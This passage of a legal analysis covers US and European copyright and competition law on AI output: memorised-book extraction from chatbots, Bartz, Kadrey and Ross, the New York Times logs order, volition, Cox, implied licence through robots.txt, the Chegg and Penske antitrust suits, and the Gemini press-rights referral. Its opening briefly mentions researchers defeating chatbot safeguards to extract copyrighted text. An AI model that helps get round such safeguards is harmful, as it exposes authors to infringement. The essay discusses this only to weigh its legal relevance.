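It is unclear how much effort a court should assume users will make to extract text. Leval relied on what the plaintiffs' researchers could get out of Google Books by trying hard, so deliberate tests of an AI system should be relevant too. But those researchers used only the search box, which anyone could use, so a court might reasonably give less weight to text obtained by defeating a safeguard than to the three-quarters of a novel that Gemini supplied on request.

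Leval also thought hardly anyone would assemble a book from snippets when books are fairly cheap. The same reasoning applies to extracting *Harry Potter* from Claude, which cost about $120 in usage charges. Extracting it from Gemini cost $2.44, less than most paperbacks, although nearly a quarter of the text was missing.

### What the rulings on training assumed about output

#### *Bartz* and *Kadrey*

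In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge Alsup ruled in June 2025 that training Claude on books was fair use. The authors had not alleged that Claude ever gave a user an infringing copy of their work, and Anthropic had placed filtering software between the model and its users. Alsup was prepared to assume that the model had memorised the books. He compared the filter to Google's limits on how many snippets a person could see, and said that the authors would have had a different case if infringing text had reached users. (He did not excuse Anthropic's collection of pirated books, and the company later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle that part of the dispute.)

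Ahmed and colleagues ran their experiments a few weeks after this ruling. Their results from Claude do not show that Alsup was wrong, because the plaintiffs in *Bartz* had offered no such evidence and ordinary users do not try to defeat safeguards. But an author with results like these would have a stronger case than those plaintiffs did.

In *Kadrey v. Meta*, even prompts designed to make Llama repeat its training text produced no more than about 50 words from any of the plaintiffs' books. Judge Chhabria thought this was too little to matter. The plaintiffs also had no evidence for the more promising theory of market dilution, so Meta won.

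The low figures for *Sandman Slim* in the table fit Chhabria's finding, but that finding depended heavily on who had sued. J.K. Rowling could have presented far better evidence against the same family of models.

Sag argues in his brief in the OpenAI case that *Bartz* and *Kadrey* applied the existing principle behind *HathiTrust* and Google Books about copying that does not pass the author's expression on to readers. If he is right, a company cannot rely on these rulings to defend training while ignoring what its model produces, since the defendants won partly because of the absence of copied output.

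#### *Ross*

*Thomson Reuters v. Ross* shows that an AI company can be liable for copying text even if its users never see it. Ross trained its system on Westlaw headnotes that it never showed to customers. It had first asked to license Westlaw's content, but Thomson Reuters refused, according to Jenner & Block's *Court decides that use of copyrighted works in AI training is not*.

In 2025, Judge Bibas followed Google Books on the third factor and counted it in Ross's favour because Ross had made none of the headnotes available to the public. Ross lost anyway because it had copied the headnotes to build a competitor to Westlaw. Sag objected in a blog post, *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)* (2025), that Bibas had not addressed seemingly comparable cases about plagiarism detection, library digitisation and book search. The objection is fair, since the copying in those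 cases was also out of public view.

The Third Circuit discussed Google Books when it affirmed the ruling in September 2026. Brinsa (2026), in *Fair Use Looks Past the Model*, explains that the court thought Google's search served a different purpose from reading the books and could lead people to buy them. Ross, however, wanted to replace Westlaw. Montgomery-Reeves noted that Ross had advertised itself against Westlaw at similar prices, and that some law firms had switched. The court accepted that training was arguably a slightly different use of the headnotes, but called it "minimally transformative at best" (quoted in TechSpot, *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial*, 2026).

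The court also did not accept convenience as a justification. Ross could have written its training questions from about ten million free court opinions, but it used the headnotes because that was easier. On the third factor, the appeals court reached the opposite result from Bibas. Ross pointed out that it had used only 0.08 per cent of Westlaw's 28 million headnotes. According to Brinsa, the court replied that each headnote was a complete work and that Ross had taken more than it needed.

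This reasoning could help the news publishers' argument about purpose. But a RAG system needs recent articles, whereas Ross could have managed without the headnotes. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that copyright lawyers expect the reasoning to be tested almost immediately in other AI cases. Judges in New York and California do not have to follow that reasoning.

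Ross asked the full Third Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that "at every turn, the panel asked the wrong question", according to Law360's *Westlaw AI Fight Warrants Full Court Review, 3rd Circ. Told*. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Copyright Case Heads to the Supreme Court After Appeals Court Refuses* that the court refused on 2 December 2026, and that Ross's lawyers say Ross will now take the case to the Supreme Court. The Supreme Court accepts very few of the cases it is asked to hear. If it took this one, it could decide for the first time whether training an AI system on protected work is fair use.

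### The publishers' prompts and the 20 million logs

The *New York Times* supported its complaint against OpenAI with outputs it had obtained itself. OpenAI replied that this had taken a great many attempts, and that the prompts often included part of the article the newspaper was trying to extract. It said ordinary people do not use ChatGPT that way. The publishers could not easily check this claim because only OpenAI had records of ordinary use.

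A publisher's test shows what a system can reproduce, but a court may also want to know how often the system copies its sources. Cooper and colleagues suggest that the practical risk may be small if a passage takes thousands of prompts to extract. OpenAI's figures on how little text the publishers' experts extracted are some evidence that copying is rare, but those prompts did not come from ordinary users either.

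The publishers therefore asked for ChatGPT's conversation logs. OpenAI agreed to prepare a sample of 20 million conversations, then proposed to search them itself and hand over only those that involved the publishers' work. On 7 November 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million, with identifying details removed. The company objected that more than 99.99 per cent of the conversations had nothing to do with the case and that its users expected privacy.

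Wang declined to reconsider the order in December, and Judge Stein upheld it in January 2026. Conversations that contain none of the publishers' text can still be relevant, because OpenAI's fair use defence depends partly on how people use ChatGPT. The conversations could therefore help either side. If almost all of them turn out to be about subjects such as recipes and homework, that will help OpenAI.

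A random sample of this size can detect quite rare events. If one conversation in 100,000 contained a copied passage, the sample would include about 200 such conversations. If the sample included none, the true rate would very probably be below one in six million, which could still mean more than a thousand cases among ten billion conversations.

The sample is less useful for judging RAG because most of it predates ChatGPT's main search feature. It runs from December 2022 to November 2024, and OpenAI introduced that feature only at the end of October 2024, though an earlier browsing tool had been available since May 2023.

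### Who makes the copy

If ChatGPT reproduces an article, the one who copied it might be either the user who asked for the answer or OpenAI, whose software generated it automatically. Direct infringement requires volitional conduct, which is why Gordon Roy Parker's claim over Google's search excerpts failed.

The most helpful precedent for AI companies is the Second Circuit's decision in *Cartoon Network v. CSC Holdings* (2008). The cable company Cablevision let customers record programmes on its central servers instead of a box at home. The court held that the customer who pressed the button made the recording. It distinguished asking a shop assistant to copy something from giving a command to a machine that carries it out automatically. An AI company can argue that its chatbot is such a machine.

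That argument is strongest if a user uploads an article and asks the chatbot to repeat it, since the user chose the work and supplied the copy. It is weaker for RAG, where the user asks a question and the company's software chooses the pages. It is also weaker for memorised text, because the developer chose the training data and the user may not know whose words are in the answer. A user who pastes in the start of an article and asks for the rest is somewhere in between, because they chose the work but didn't supply the missing text.

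In his 2014 dissent in *ABC v. Aereo*, a case about streaming television, Justice Antonin Scalia treated who chooses the content as crucial. He contrasted a copy shop, whose customers decide what to copy, with a video-on-demand service, which decides what to offer. The Second Circuit relied on a similar point when it held that TVEyes made its own copies. Perplexity argues in the CNN case that it is not responsible for automated responses, but it would have to overcome the TVEyes decision because its system selects the pages it uses.

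The volition defence is much weaker for copies made before anyone asks a question, because a company that crawls websites or assembles training data has plainly decided to do so. Hiring someone else to do the copying may not avoid liability either. LegalEase and its subcontractor copied the headnotes for Ross, and on appeal Ross did not dispute that it was responsible for their copying.

### Liability for what users do

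Even if the user makes the copy, the company may be liable for contributing to the infringement. Until 2026, courts commonly found contributory infringement if a company knew about someone's infringement and materially contributed to it. OpenAI and Microsoft asked Stein to dismiss such claims, and he refused in April 2025.

Stein thought the publishers had plausibly alleged that users were receiving infringing copies and that the companies had reason to know about it. The *Times* said that it had told the companies about the infringement and that press reports had described ChatGPT's copying. The companies also relied on the 1984 *Sony* decision about video recorders, but Stein was not persuaded, because OpenAI has a continuing relationship with ChatGPT's users, while Sony had no further dealings with people after they bought a recorder.

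The Supreme Court then narrowed contributory liability in *Cox v. Sony Music* on 25 March 2026. Record companies had sent Cox, an internet provider, more than 160,000 notices about subscribers sharing music illegally. In 2019 a jury awarded the companies $1 billion, largely because Cox had kept serving people it knew to be repeat infringers.

All nine justices ruled for Cox. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that knowing about infringement and continuing to provide the service is not enough. The provider must intend people to use its service to infringe, which can be proved only by showing that it induced the infringement or offered a service tailored to infringement, meaning one with no substantial lawful use. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but thought the majority had needlessly ruled out other grounds for liability.

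Stein's April 2025 reasoning about knowledge would probably not be enough after *Cox*. ChatGPT has many lawful uses, so the publishers would need to prove inducement. They might be able to do so against a company that advertised its chatbot as a way to read paywalled articles. Inducement would be harder to prove if the company had only promised to save people from reading the news, because a summary can do that without copying anything protected.

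*Cox* leaves two other routes to liability open. One is vicarious liability, which applies to a company that can control the infringement and profits directly from it. The *Times* also pleaded this claim, and OpenAI and Microsoft did not ask Stein to dismiss it in 2025. An AI company has much more control over its chatbot's answers than Cox had over its subscribers' downloads, because it can filter the answers. The publishers would still have to show that the company profits from the infringement, not just from subscriptions in general.

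The other route is direct infringement, and *Cox* has made the volition dispute more important. Before *Cox*, an AI company that convinced a court that its users make the copies still faced a contributory claim. Now it might escape liability, leaving the publisher to sue individual users, many of whom would have a good fair use defence and little money. Publishers therefore have good reason to argue that the company itself makes the copy. They probably have the stronger argument, except where a user uploads the text, because the company chose the sources and its system produced the words.

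## Whether publishers consent to snippets and AI summaries

A company that copies a text with the owner's permission does not infringe, so it doesn't need to argue fair use or dispute who made the copy. Most website owners have never signed anything that lets Google show their pages. In an early case about its stored copies of web pages, Google argued that a site owner could give permission by putting pages online and leaving them open to its crawler. Lawyers call permission that a court infers from conduct an implied licence.

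### Blake Field and the "Cached" link

In January 2004, a Nevada lawyer named Blake Field wrote 51 works in three days, registered the copyright in each and posted them on his own website, where anyone could read them free. He hoped Google would copy them. At the time, many Google search results had a "Cached" link to Google's stored copy of the page. A site owner could remove that link with a "no-archive" tag, a line of code that took seconds to add and did not affect the page's place in the results. Field knew about the tag and left it out. He also set up a robots.txt file, which sets which pages crawlers may visit, and used it to allow all crawlers.

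Field sued in April 2004 and eventually asked for $2.55 million, or $50,000 per work. Judge Robert Jones ruled for Google in January 2006. In the US District Court for the District of Nevada's *Field vs. Google Inc* (2006), he found that Field had "decided to manufacture a claim" in the hope of making money from Google's standard practice. Google won on five grounds:

1. Google had not made the copies at issue. Field objected only to the copies that people received when they clicked "Cached", and Jones thought that those people made them, because Google's computers simply responded to the click.
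2. Field had given Google an implied licence. He knew that Google would treat a missing tag as permission, and he deliberately left the tag out.
3. Estoppel, a rule that stops people from suing over conduct they encouraged, also barred the claim. Field had kept quiet so that Google would go ahead. Google did not know that he objected, and would have removed the links if it had.
4. Fair use excused any copying that Google had done.
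5. A safe harbour in the Digital Millennium Copyright Act protected Google from paying damages for temporary storage. Google kept pages for about 14 to 20 days, and an appeals court had already accepted 14 days in a case about AOL.

On fair use, Jones found that the stored copies served purposes the live pages could not. People used them when a site was down or to see how a page had changed, and Google highlighted the search terms in them. Google showed no advertisements on the copies and put a notice at the top with links to the live page. Because these uses required storing whole pages, Jones treated the third factor as neutral.

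Jones found no harm to any market, since Field had never earned anything from the works. Field replied that he had lost the fee Google could have paid him, but Jones saw no evidence that anyone sold licences for "Cached" links. Disney and ESPN let Google show stored copies of their pages when they could easily have stopped it. Jones also credited Google with good faith because it removed the links to Field's pages as soon as it learned of the lawsuit, before Field had formally served it.

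The first ground is the least useful to an AI company, because Field did not challenge the copies that Google's crawler made.

### When silence counts as permission

Field's claim was easy to defeat because he admitted that he knew about the copying and how to prevent it. In 2008, a federal court in Pennsylvania applied the same reasoning to Gordon Roy Parker, who had sued Yahoo and Microsoft over their stored copies of his website. Schwimmer Legal's *Search Engine 'Cache' Function Covered by Implied License* (2008) points out that Parker also admitted knowing about the practice, and that the search engines had apparently copied the works from his own site, not from someone else's pirated version. But the judge let part of the claim continue because Parker alleged that the companies had kept showing his pages after he sued. A lawsuit clearly shows that the owner no longer consents, and an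 owner can usually withdraw permission if the company gave nothing in return for it.

At least one New York judge has been less willing to infer consent. Meltwater, a press-monitoring company, argued that news sites had licensed its copying by not using robots.txt to keep its crawler out. Judge Cote rejected that defence, partly because it would have required copyright owners to stop copiers, instead of requiring copiers to get permission.

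Implied licence is still a reasonable argument for ordinary search snippets. Publishers know that Google shows snippets, many work hard to appear in search results, and those who dislike snippets can turn them off with a tag. ARL (2007), writing for libraries that wanted to archive websites, similarly said that the defences in *Field* are strongest where a site has not used the no-archive tag.

The argument is weaker for AI Overviews. Google introduced them in the United States in May 2024, so publishers could not have had them in mind when they posted older pages. A publisher who leaves a page up today knows about them, but may stay silent for a reason other than consent. Field could have refused the "Cached" link without losing anything else, whereas a publisher who uses the older controls to refuse AI Overviews also loses its search snippet. Many publishers have also objected by complaining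 to regulators or going to court.

Google has begun a pilot that pays roughly 100 publishers for contributions to AI Overviews, AI Mode and Gemini, according to reporting cited in PYMNTS's *US Judge Dismisses Publisher Antitrust Cases Against Google Over AI Search* (2026). The payments do not prove that Google needs permission, but they would make it harder to repeat Jones's 2006 finding that nobody sells this kind of licence.

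### What each control does

Site owners can give Google instructions in a robots.txt file or in tags in a page's code. The robots.txt file covers all or part of a site, and Google's crawler, Googlebot, reads it before visiting a page. Tags cover the page they are on, and Googlebot has to open that page to read them. The table is based on Google's guidance to site owners.

| Control | What it asks Google to do | Effect on AI Overviews | Cost to the publisher |
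|---|---|---|---|
| robots.txt rule against Googlebot | Not crawl the page | Google does not collect the page's text | At most a bare link in search results |
| noindex | Leave the page out of search results | Keeps the page out | All traffic to that page from Google Search |
| nosnippet | List the page without an extract | Google may not use the text as direct input | The ordinary snippet |
| max-snippet | Limit the extract to a set number of characters | The same limit applies to the text used as input | Longer snippets |
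| Google-Extended | Not use the site to train future Gemini models or to ground answers in the Gemini app | None | Use as a source in the Gemini app |

Google-Extended does not apply to AI Overviews, because Google treats them as part of Search. A newspaper can use it to keep its articles out of Gemini's training and still find them summarised at the top of a results page. Of the controls available to publishers, it is the most likely to mislead them, because its name suggests that it covers Google's AI products in general.

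Publishers can also easily combine the controls badly. If a publisher blocks Googlebot in robots.txt and adds a noindex tag, the crawler can't read the tag, so the bare link may stay in the results. A related attribute, data-nosnippet, lets a publisher withhold part of a page. A newspaper could, for example, withhold everything except its opening paragraph, but Google could then use that paragraph in both the snippet and the Overview.

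None of these older controls lets a publisher turn off AI Overviews but keep the ordinary snippet. A publisher who uses nosnippet still appears in the results, but with only a title and a link to attract clicks. Google can still take the same facts from another site that reported the story. In January 2026, Google said it was exploring a control that would let sites opt out of its AI search features specifically.

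Google's rivals do not always bundle these choices. OpenAI, for example, uses different crawler names for training and search, so a site can refuse one and allow the other.

A court looking for consent in these instructions would often find mixed evidence. The page on which PYMNTS reported the Penske and Chegg rulings has one tag that allows snippets of any length and another that reserves the publisher's rights over text and data mining. Website software often adds the first kind of tag automatically, so the tag is weak evidence that anyone at PYMNTS decided to let Google summarise its articles.

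### Ziff Davis and the "keep off the grass" sign

Some publishers have clearly refused access to crawlers. Ziff Davis alleged that it used robots.txt files to instruct OpenAI's crawler, GPTBot, to stay away, and that GPTBot copied its articles anyway. It sued for copyright infringement and also under section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids circumventing technology that "effectively controls access" to a protected work. Congress wrote that section with technology like encrypted discs in mind.

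Judge Stein dismissed the section 1201 claim in *Ziff Davis et al. v. OpenAI et al* on 15 December 2025, for two reasons. Stein (2025) first held that robots.txt does not control access. Under the statute, an access control must require the visitor to supply some information, or go through some process, to reach the work. A crawler can ignore robots.txt and open the page without doing either, much as a person can walk across a lawn past a "keep off the grass" sign.

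His second reason was that OpenAI had not circumvented anything. Circumvention means disabling or getting around a barrier, for example by decrypting a file or hacking into a computer. Ziff Davis had alleged only that OpenAI disregarded a request.

The publisher's best precedent was *Healthcare Advocates v. Harding* (2007), in which a Pennsylvania court treated robots.txt as an access control. Stein distinguished it because the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, was set up so that a robots.txt file actually stopped users from viewing a site's archived pages. The Pennsylvania court had also warned that its finding did not apply to robots.txt in general.

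Stein's reading of section 1201 is persuasive, but the ruling does not make it lawful to copy a site against its publisher's instructions. OpenAI's motion did not cover Ziff Davis's main infringement claims, over training and outputs, and those claims continued. The ignored instruction may even help Ziff Davis on them. The finding of consent in *Field* depended on a missing tag, but Ziff Davis had told OpenAI's crawler to keep out, so OpenAI could hardly argue that Ziff Davis consented by silence.

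A publisher that wants protection under section 1201 probably needs a barrier that a crawler has to defeat, such as a password or a paywall. Ziff Davis generally has neither, because it earns much of its money from advertising and commissions on products its readers buy.

In 2026 a judge also dismissed a section 1201 claim by Google, which had accused SerpApi, a company that scrapes search results, of bypassing a system called SearchGuard. PPC Land reported that the judge dismissed the claim because Google had described its results pages as a mixture, only some of which contained copyrighted material. Google has since amended its claim.

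### Content in exchange for traffic

Publishers that want to stay in Google Search have a different complaint from Ziff Davis's. They let Googlebot crawl their pages but object to how Google now uses them. Two of these publishers, Chegg and Penske Media, sued Google over this in 2025 under competition law.

Chegg sued Google in February 2025. According to Fortune (2025), Chegg said that AI Overviews and featured snippets, the extracts Google places above its other results, reduced clicks to Chegg's site by giving people answers. Penske sued Google in September. CJR linked Penske's choice of antitrust law to the rulings of June 2025, when two judges in San Francisco sided with Anthropic and Meta over training AI on books.

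Those rulings cannot explain why Chegg made the same choice four months earlier. Both companies more likely avoided copyright claims because they would have had to show that Overviews took their expression. That would have been hard for Chegg, whose explanations of schoolwork are full of facts and methods. Under an antitrust theory, a lost visitor could count as harm even if the Overview repeated only facts.

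The companies described a bargain in which publishers let Google copy and index their pages, and Google sent them readers who brought in advertising and subscription income. They said Google then began using the same pages for answers that kept readers on its own site, and that publishers could not refuse without becoming less visible in search. Penske called this "coercive reciprocal dealing", meaning that Google used its power over search traffic, which publishers needed, to make them let it use their pages this way.

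Slashdot's *Judge Dismisses Chegg and Penske Antitrust Lawsuits Targeting Google AI Search* (2026), which excerpts an Ars Technica report, says Penske complained that it had no way to opt out. The complaint was true in that publishers could not refuse AI answers alone, which was what mattered to Penske, but nosnippet did exist. According to an earlier PYMNTS report, Google replied that publishers could block indexing altogether and that it had never guaranteed anyone a particular amount of traffic.

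#### The first dismissal, in March

Both cases went to Judge Amit Mehta in Washington, who had ruled in 2024 that Google illegally maintained its monopoly in search. But on 20 March 2026 he dismissed a similar suit by two local newspaper companies, Helena World Chronicle of Arkansas and Emmerich Newspapers of Mississippi.

In *Helena World Chronicle, LLC et al. v. Google LLC et al*, in the US District Court for the District of Columbia, the newspapers alleged that Google supplied 95 per cent of the visits that reach news sites through search engines. For Emmerich, the next largest search engine was DuckDuckGo, with 0.17 per cent. The newspapers also alleged that they would lose their place at the top of the results if they refused to let Google use their articles for AI training or grounding. At that stage Mehta had to assume this was true, although Google says in its guidance that Google-Extended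 does not affect a site's ranking.

The newspapers lost largely because of their position in the market. A private antitrust plaintiff must have suffered its injury in the market where the defendant restrained competition. The newspapers said they took part in the search market as suppliers of content for Google's index, or else as buyers of its traffic, and Mehta rejected both descriptions. Bloomberg Law's *Google Beats News Publishers' 'Monopoly Broth' Antitrust Claims* (2026) reports that he also found claims time-barred. (The suit challenged Google's purchases of Android, YouTube and DeepMind, the latest of which dated from 2014.)

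The newspapers had also accused Google of tying, which means selling one product only to customers who take another. Press Gazette reported that Mehta thought the newspapers' facts instead described selling one product on condition that the buyer supply a different one in return. He also accepted Google's argument that Search and AI Overviews were not separate products.

That was close to the theory Chegg and Penske had pleaded, so they had some reason to hope for a better result. In May they asked for a hearing and told Mehta that their claims differed from Helena's "in outcome-determinative ways", according to MLex's *Chegg, Penske Media seek oral argument on Google's motions to dismiss* (2026).

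#### The second dismissal, in September

Mehta dismissed both suits on 30 September 2026, focusing on whether the companies had ever made a bargain with Google. Bryant (2026), in *Penske Media Lawsuit Against Google for AI Search Summaries of Articles Dismissed*, quotes him as writing that they had pleaded only an expectation that Google would send them traffic, and that "an expectation is not an agreement". In his view, the companies had described how any general search engine works.

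Mehta's ruling is legally consistent with *Field*, because an owner can give permission alone but an agreement needs a commitment from each side. The result still looks lopsided, since Jones treated a website owner's silence as permission for Google to copy, while Mehta would not treat Google's long habit of sending visitors as a promise to keep doing so. Mehta's reasoning could cause Google some difficulty in a copyright case. If Google promised publishers nothing in return for their pages, they could probably withdraw any implied licence they gave it.

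Mehta wrote, as Rao reported, that the court was not "unsympathetic to the situation publishers now find themselves in", but thought Congress or regulators were better placed to deal with it.

#### What the ruling left open

Mehta's ruling does not decide whether Overviews infringe copyright. The claims were about competition, so he had no reason to compare an Overview with an article or to consider fair use. Readers who saw only the headlines could easily think he had settled the copyright question. Rao's headline follows the question of whether AI Overviews are killing websites with the answer that a court "just sided with Google". Bryant's headline describes a judge's dismissal of a lawsuit over "AI search summaries of articles", without mentioning antitrust.

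Some descriptions of the antitrust ruling are also too broad. Bryant writes that, according to Mehta, antitrust laws do not apply to AI Overviews of news stories. PYMNTS more carefully reports that the companies' allegations did not establish a violation. A different plaintiff, such as a rival search engine, might be able to show an injury that these publishers could not.

Publishers can still sue for copyright infringement, as Hachette and others did in July, and they can go to regulators, as Mehta suggested. Rao repeats The Information's suggestion that publishers now have few options apart from licensing deals with Google, but this understates what they can do.

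Neither Rao nor PYMNTS mentioned an appeal, but both published within two days of the ruling. The losing side in a federal civil case normally has 30 days from the final judgment to file an appeal.

### Opt-outs through competition regulators

European competition authorities can act without finding an agreement between Google and publishers. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can set rules in advance for companies it designates as having "strategic market status", meaning substantial and entrenched power in a digital market. It designated Google in general search on 10 October 2025, including AI Overviews and AI Mode.

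On 28 January 2026, the CMA proposed requiring Google to let publishers keep their content out of AI features such as Overviews while remaining in ordinary search. Publishers would also be able to stop Google from using their content to train AI models outside search, and Google would have to take practical steps to credit them properly in AI answers. The proposal was open for comment until 25 February, and the CMA could change it before imposing any requirements. Google also announced on 28 January that it was exploring a separate control.

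This would address the main weakness in inferring consent from a publisher's silence. If a publisher could turn off AI Overviews without losing its snippet, as Field could have turned off the "Cached" link, then leaving them on would be better evidence that it agreed. The rule, though not Google's choice, might therefore strengthen its implied licence argument, at least for publishers that know about the control and do not use it.

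The January proposal would not have set a price for content. A publisher that could keep its content out of the Overviews would have more bargaining power, but perhaps not much more if its competitors stayed in and took its place. Large publishers with distinctive reporting would probably gain the most.

On 9 December 2025, the European Commission opened a formal investigation into whether Google had abused a dominant position in breach of Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. One of its concerns, similar to Penske's, is that Google uses publishers' content for AI Overviews and AI Mode without paying them appropriately, and that publishers cannot refuse without losing access to Google Search. The Commission is also examining Google's use of YouTube videos to train its models, and whether Google shuts out rival AI developers, who are not allowed to train their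 models on YouTube content.

| | UK | EU |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Rules for a designated company | Ban on abuse of a dominant position |
| Must the authority prove a past violation? | No | Yes |
| Opening position on refusal | Google should offer a separate opt-out | The lack of one may be an abuse |
| Opening position on payment | No price set | Lack of appropriate payment may be an abuse |

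The EU case covers payment more directly, but the Commission still has to prove the allegations it is investigating and has no legal deadline for doing so. If it finds a violation, it can order Google to change its conduct and fine the company up to 10 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover.

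## How European law treats short extracts and chatbot answers

Google could not have defended its book snippets in a European court as it did in New York, because EU law has a list of specific copyright exceptions rather than a general fair use defence. The InfoSoc Directive, the EU's 2001 statute on copyright online, contains one exception that every member state must adopt, for certain temporary copies, and 20 optional ones, for purposes such as quotation, news reporting, teaching and parody. Even a listed use must not conflict with the normal exploitation of the work or unreasonably harm its owner. In 2019 the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which interprets EU law for national courts, held that judges cannot add exceptions, even to protect press freedom.

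A judge limited to a fixed list of exceptions cannot excuse a short extract merely because it does no harm. Much of the European argument is therefore about what the owner's right covers and how short a protected extract can be.

### Eleven words from a Danish newspaper

Infopaq, a Danish press-monitoring company, scanned newspapers, converted the images to text and used software to search for its clients' keywords. For each match, it recorded the newspaper's name, the date and page, how far into the article the keyword appeared, and the keyword with five words on either side. One extract, for the keyword "TDC", quoted part of a sentence about the telephone company's expected sale. The Danish newspaper publishers' association said Infopaq needed permission for this process. Denmark's Supreme Court asked the CJEU whether storing and printing 11 words counted as reproducing a work "in part".

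In *Infopaq v. Danske Dagblades Forening* (2009), the CJEU held that copyright could protect a short extract from an article. Part of a work gets the same protection as the whole if it expresses the author's own intellectual creation. Single words do not meet that test, but a writer's choice and ordering of words can, and the Court would not rule out that one sentence, or even part of one, could be original enough. It also noted that a client whose keyword appeared several times in an article would receive several extracts, which together might reveal more of the article. The Danish court had to decide whether Infopaq's extracts were original enough.

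*Infopaq* means only that an extract is not safe just because it is short. The case does not protect every 11-word extract, though people sometimes cite it as if it did. The number came from the settings of Infopaq's software. A fragment reporting that someone expects to buy TDC, for example, contains very little that a journalist created.

The company also relied on the exception for temporary copies, which covers copies that are transient, form an essential part of a technical process and have no economic significance of their own. The printed extracts did not qualify because each lasted until somebody decided to throw it away. The exception may be more useful to a chatbot's operator, because a chatbot can delete a fetched page once it has written an answer.

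### News excerpts in Brussels and London

Copiepresse, which manages rights for French- and German-language Belgian newspapers, sued Google over the headlines and opening lines on Google News and over Google's "Cached" copies of the newspapers' pages. It won in the Brussels trial court in 2006, when Google did not appear, and again in 2007, after Google appeared. The Brussels Court of Appeal upheld the result in May 2011.

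The appeal judges applied *Infopaq* and found that the opening lines of an article could contain enough of the journalist's creation to qualify for protection. The quotation exception did not apply, because Belgian law allowed quotation for purposes such as criticism and review, and Google News placed extracts side by side without commenting on them. Google also argued that the newspapers could have used robots.txt to keep its crawler out. The court held that copyright requires permission in advance and does not oblige owners to object. Judge Cote later took a similar view in the Meltwater case in New York, though Judge Jones had earlier taken the opposite view in Blake Field's case.

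The newspapers gained little from winning. In July 2011 Google removed them from its ordinary search results as well as from Google News, saying that the court's order covered both. The newspapers called this retaliation, and Google restored them once they confirmed that it could list them in search without paying a penalty. In the December 2012 settlement, Google paid the newspapers' legal costs and agreed to work with them on advertising, but said it was not paying to include their content.

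In the UK, the Newspaper Licensing Agency sued Meltwater, the press-monitoring company that later lost to the Associated Press. Meltwater's British reports gave a headline, the opening words of the story and a short extract around the client's keyword. Meltwater had agreed to take a licence itself, so the dispute was over whether its clients needed one too. Mrs Justice Proudman ruled in November 2010 that they did, and the Court of Appeal agreed in July 2011. She found that some headlines were literary works in their own right because of the skill involved in writing them, and that even an extract as short as those in *Infopaq* could be a substantial part of an article. Fair dealing, Britain's narrower counterpart to fair use, did not cover a commercial monitoring service.

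The clients' trade association then asked the higher courts whether clients needed a licence just to read the reports on Meltwater's website, since a browser copies every page it shows. In 2013 the UK Supreme Court thought they did not, and in 2014 the CJEU confirmed that the temporary copies exception covered browsing. Reading an infringing extract on a screen is therefore not an infringement, though putting it there may be.

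The copier fared worse in both cases than Google did in the snippet view case. But they are weaker evidence about ordinary web search than they look, because Copiepresse complained about a news service and the London judges considered a paid one.

### A separate right for newspapers

A newspaper that relies on copyright has to show that it owns the rights in each article, and some of its journalists may not have transferred theirs. Article 15 of Directive 2019/790 gives press publishers rights of their own. They can forbid an "information society service provider", in practice an online company such as Google, to reproduce their publications online or make them available to the public there. *CJEU receives first referral on chatbots and copyright* (2025), on the copyright blog IPKat, explains that these rights are equivalent to the reproduction and making available rights in the InfoSoc Directive.

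The right lasts two years from the start of the year after publication. It does not cover:

- private or non-commercial use by individuals
- links
- individual words or "very short extracts".

The directive sets no word limit for a very short extract. The only guidance, in its preamble, is that countries should read the exclusion in a way that leaves the right effective. Under the French statute, the right is no longer effective if short extracts replace the publication or spare the reader from consulting it. The Italian statute uses a similar test. A fixed limit would have been easier to program, but it would have ignored the article's length, which was very important in the American *Meltwater* case.

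Using the same extract can therefore have different legal results under ordinary copyright and the press publishers' right. An eleven-word extract may be too short for Article 15 to protect, but copying it may still infringe the journalist's copyright if the words are creative enough.

The CJEU's Grand Chamber ruled on the nature of the press publishers' right on 12 May 2026. Italy had let its communications regulator set "fair compensation" when a publisher and a platform could not agree, and Meta challenged the system. Rosati (2026), in *Italian transposition of press publishers' right may be compatible with EU law*, reports that the court accepted the Italian model on two conditions. Publishers must remain able to refuse permission, because a country cannot replace an exclusive right with a mere right to payment, and platforms must not have to pay for publications they do not use.

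Rosati concludes that proposals to let AI companies train without consent, in return for a fee, have no legal foundation. That conclusion is too broad if it covers proposals for new EU legislation, because the judgment limits what member states may do when they implement the directive, but the EU could still amend the directive itself.

### Gemini and the dolphins of Lake Balaton

Neither the directive nor the Grand Chamber's judgment explains whether a chatbot "uses" an article when it reads the page and answers in its own words. The CJEU was first asked this question in a case involving a singer who wanted to keep dolphins at a Hungarian lake.

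Like Company, a Hungarian business, runs websites that earn money from advertising. One of them, balatonkornyeke.hu, covers Lake Balaton and has no paywall. On 21 July 2023 it published an article reporting that the singer Kozsó hoped to introduce freshwater dolphins into an aquarium at the lake. Somebody later asked Gemini, Google's chatbot, to summarise the article in Hungarian.

Rijo (2026), in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*, reports that Gemini gave details that the article did not contain. Gemini described a special pool on the Tihany peninsula, 25 metres long, 15 metres wide and 5 metres deep, which would hold 1,000 cubic metres of water, although a pool with those dimensions would hold 1,875. It also said that critics worried about the dolphins' health and the environment.

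Accounts of the case differ on these facts. Writing before the opinion, Bonadio (2026) said in *Preserving balance in the EU digital single market* that Like Company had typed the prompt itself and that Gemini had accurately repeated the article's key information. According to the opinion, the user is unknown and several of the details in Gemini's answer were invented. The legal scholar Andres Guadamuz noted in *First case on AI and copyright referred to the CJEU* that the article was only 579 words long, which left little room for a detailed summary. He gave the same prompt to several chatbots. ChatGPT replied with 215 words and Gemini also answered, but Claude and DeepSeek did not.

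Like Company sued Google in the Budapest Regional Court, claiming continuous infringement from June 2023 to May 2024. The company relies only on the press publishers' right and told the CJEU that it claims no copyright in the articles. At a hearing on 10 March 2026, it complained about Google Search, AI Overviews and AI Mode as well as Gemini, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Lawsuit on unauthorised use of press publications in AI chatbot outputs*.

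The Hungarian court had sent the CJEU four questions, two about training and two about answers. Maciej Szpunar, one of the Court's Advocates General, gave his opinion on 3 November 2026. An Advocate General is an independent adviser who proposes a solution before the judges deliberate.

#### The questions about training

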